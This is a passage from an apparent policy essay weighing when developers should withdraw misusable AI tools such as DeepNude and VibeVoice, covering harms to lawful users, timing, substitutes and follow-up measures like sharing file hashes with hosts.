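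A withdrawal can also signal that a use is illegitimate. A host that is unsure whether to delete copies has a better reason to do so once the developer has disowned the tool. A teenager may hesitate to use an app that its developer has called too dangerous, though no study has measured that hesitation. Many users of the booters and deepfake sites knew that what they were doing was illegal and continued anyway, so a developer's disapproval alone is unlikely to deter committed users.

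The strongest objection to withdrawal is that it also affects people who use the tool lawfully. Tse and colleagues note that cybersecurity defenders run open models on their own computers to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, and that other users need them where data must stay on site or the internet is unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers cannot repeat an experiment once a company has retired the model behind it, and that some studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, need models without safety filters. Adults who make consensual sexual images use nearly the same model abilities as abusers do.

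Lawful users and abusers can both keep their copies after a withdrawal, but lawful users are more likely to respect the developer's wishes, and a company's lawyers may insist on it. A withdrawal can therefore hurt lawful users more than the abusers who prompted it. Lawful users also lose security fixes, which matter less to someone who only wants to make a few pictures. A developer can reduce this harm by offering a safer replacement, as Microsoft did with its real-time speech model, or by giving the original to people who can show a good reason for needing it. Sen did something similar when he invited researchers to write to him from a university or company address.

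Announcing a withdrawal can draw attention to the tool, but in the cases on record most of the attention came before the withdrawal. A developer can limit further attention by leaving out details of the misuse and where to find copies. A developer can hardly withdraw a tool in secret, because people who follow these models notice when one disappears.

A withdrawal can also be mistaken for a solution. Once a company has announced that the tool is gone, journalists move on, and the company has little reason to find out whether people are still using the copies. Microsoft never published how often people had misused VibeVoice, so nobody outside the company can tell whether withdrawing it helped. This is a good argument for doing more after a withdrawal, but not for leaving the tool up. The developer can send hosts the hashes of the files, help them recognise altered copies, and publish a count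 of known misuse before and after the withdrawal. The belief that nothing can be done, which Gagnon and colleagues call defeatist, also gives a company an excuse not to act.

### When withdrawal is worth it

Withdrawal helps most early, when few people have copies and many more are about to look for the tool. In the user-months model, which uses invented figures, early withdrawal of a tool with no substitute would prevent 44% of its use over a year, compared with 2.5% if the developer withdrew it after demand had dropped and substitutes were available.

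Withdrawing a tool early is hard because evidence of misuse tends to appear at the same time as copies of the tool. DeepNude's maker withdrew it within days, which was already late. Doing so the day before Motherboard's article appeared would have been far better, but no scandal had yet forced him to consider it. Developers who want to withdraw a tool in time will therefore have to act on what it can plainly do, before anyone is harmed. Keeping the tool on their own servers at first can give them more time.

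Whether the tool has a close substitute matters almost as much. Withdrawing one adapter that imitates a celebrity achieves little, because anyone can quickly make another. Withdrawing the first easy-to-use tool of its kind may delay the harm until a rival appears, and even a few months' delay spares some people. The developer should also ask who is misusing the tool. Removing the download page may stop a curious schoolboy, but a ransomware gang will find a copy, and a hobbyist who makes fakes for others on request probably has one already.

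A developer has to weigh these conditions against what lawful users would lose. DeepNude had almost no lawful use, so even a small chance of sparing some women was reason enough to withdraw it. Withdrawing a general model would probably do more harm than good if thousands of researchers and small companies rely on it and it has several close rivals. Its developer would do better to leave it up, press hosts to remove derivatives built for abuse, and train the next version on cleaner data.
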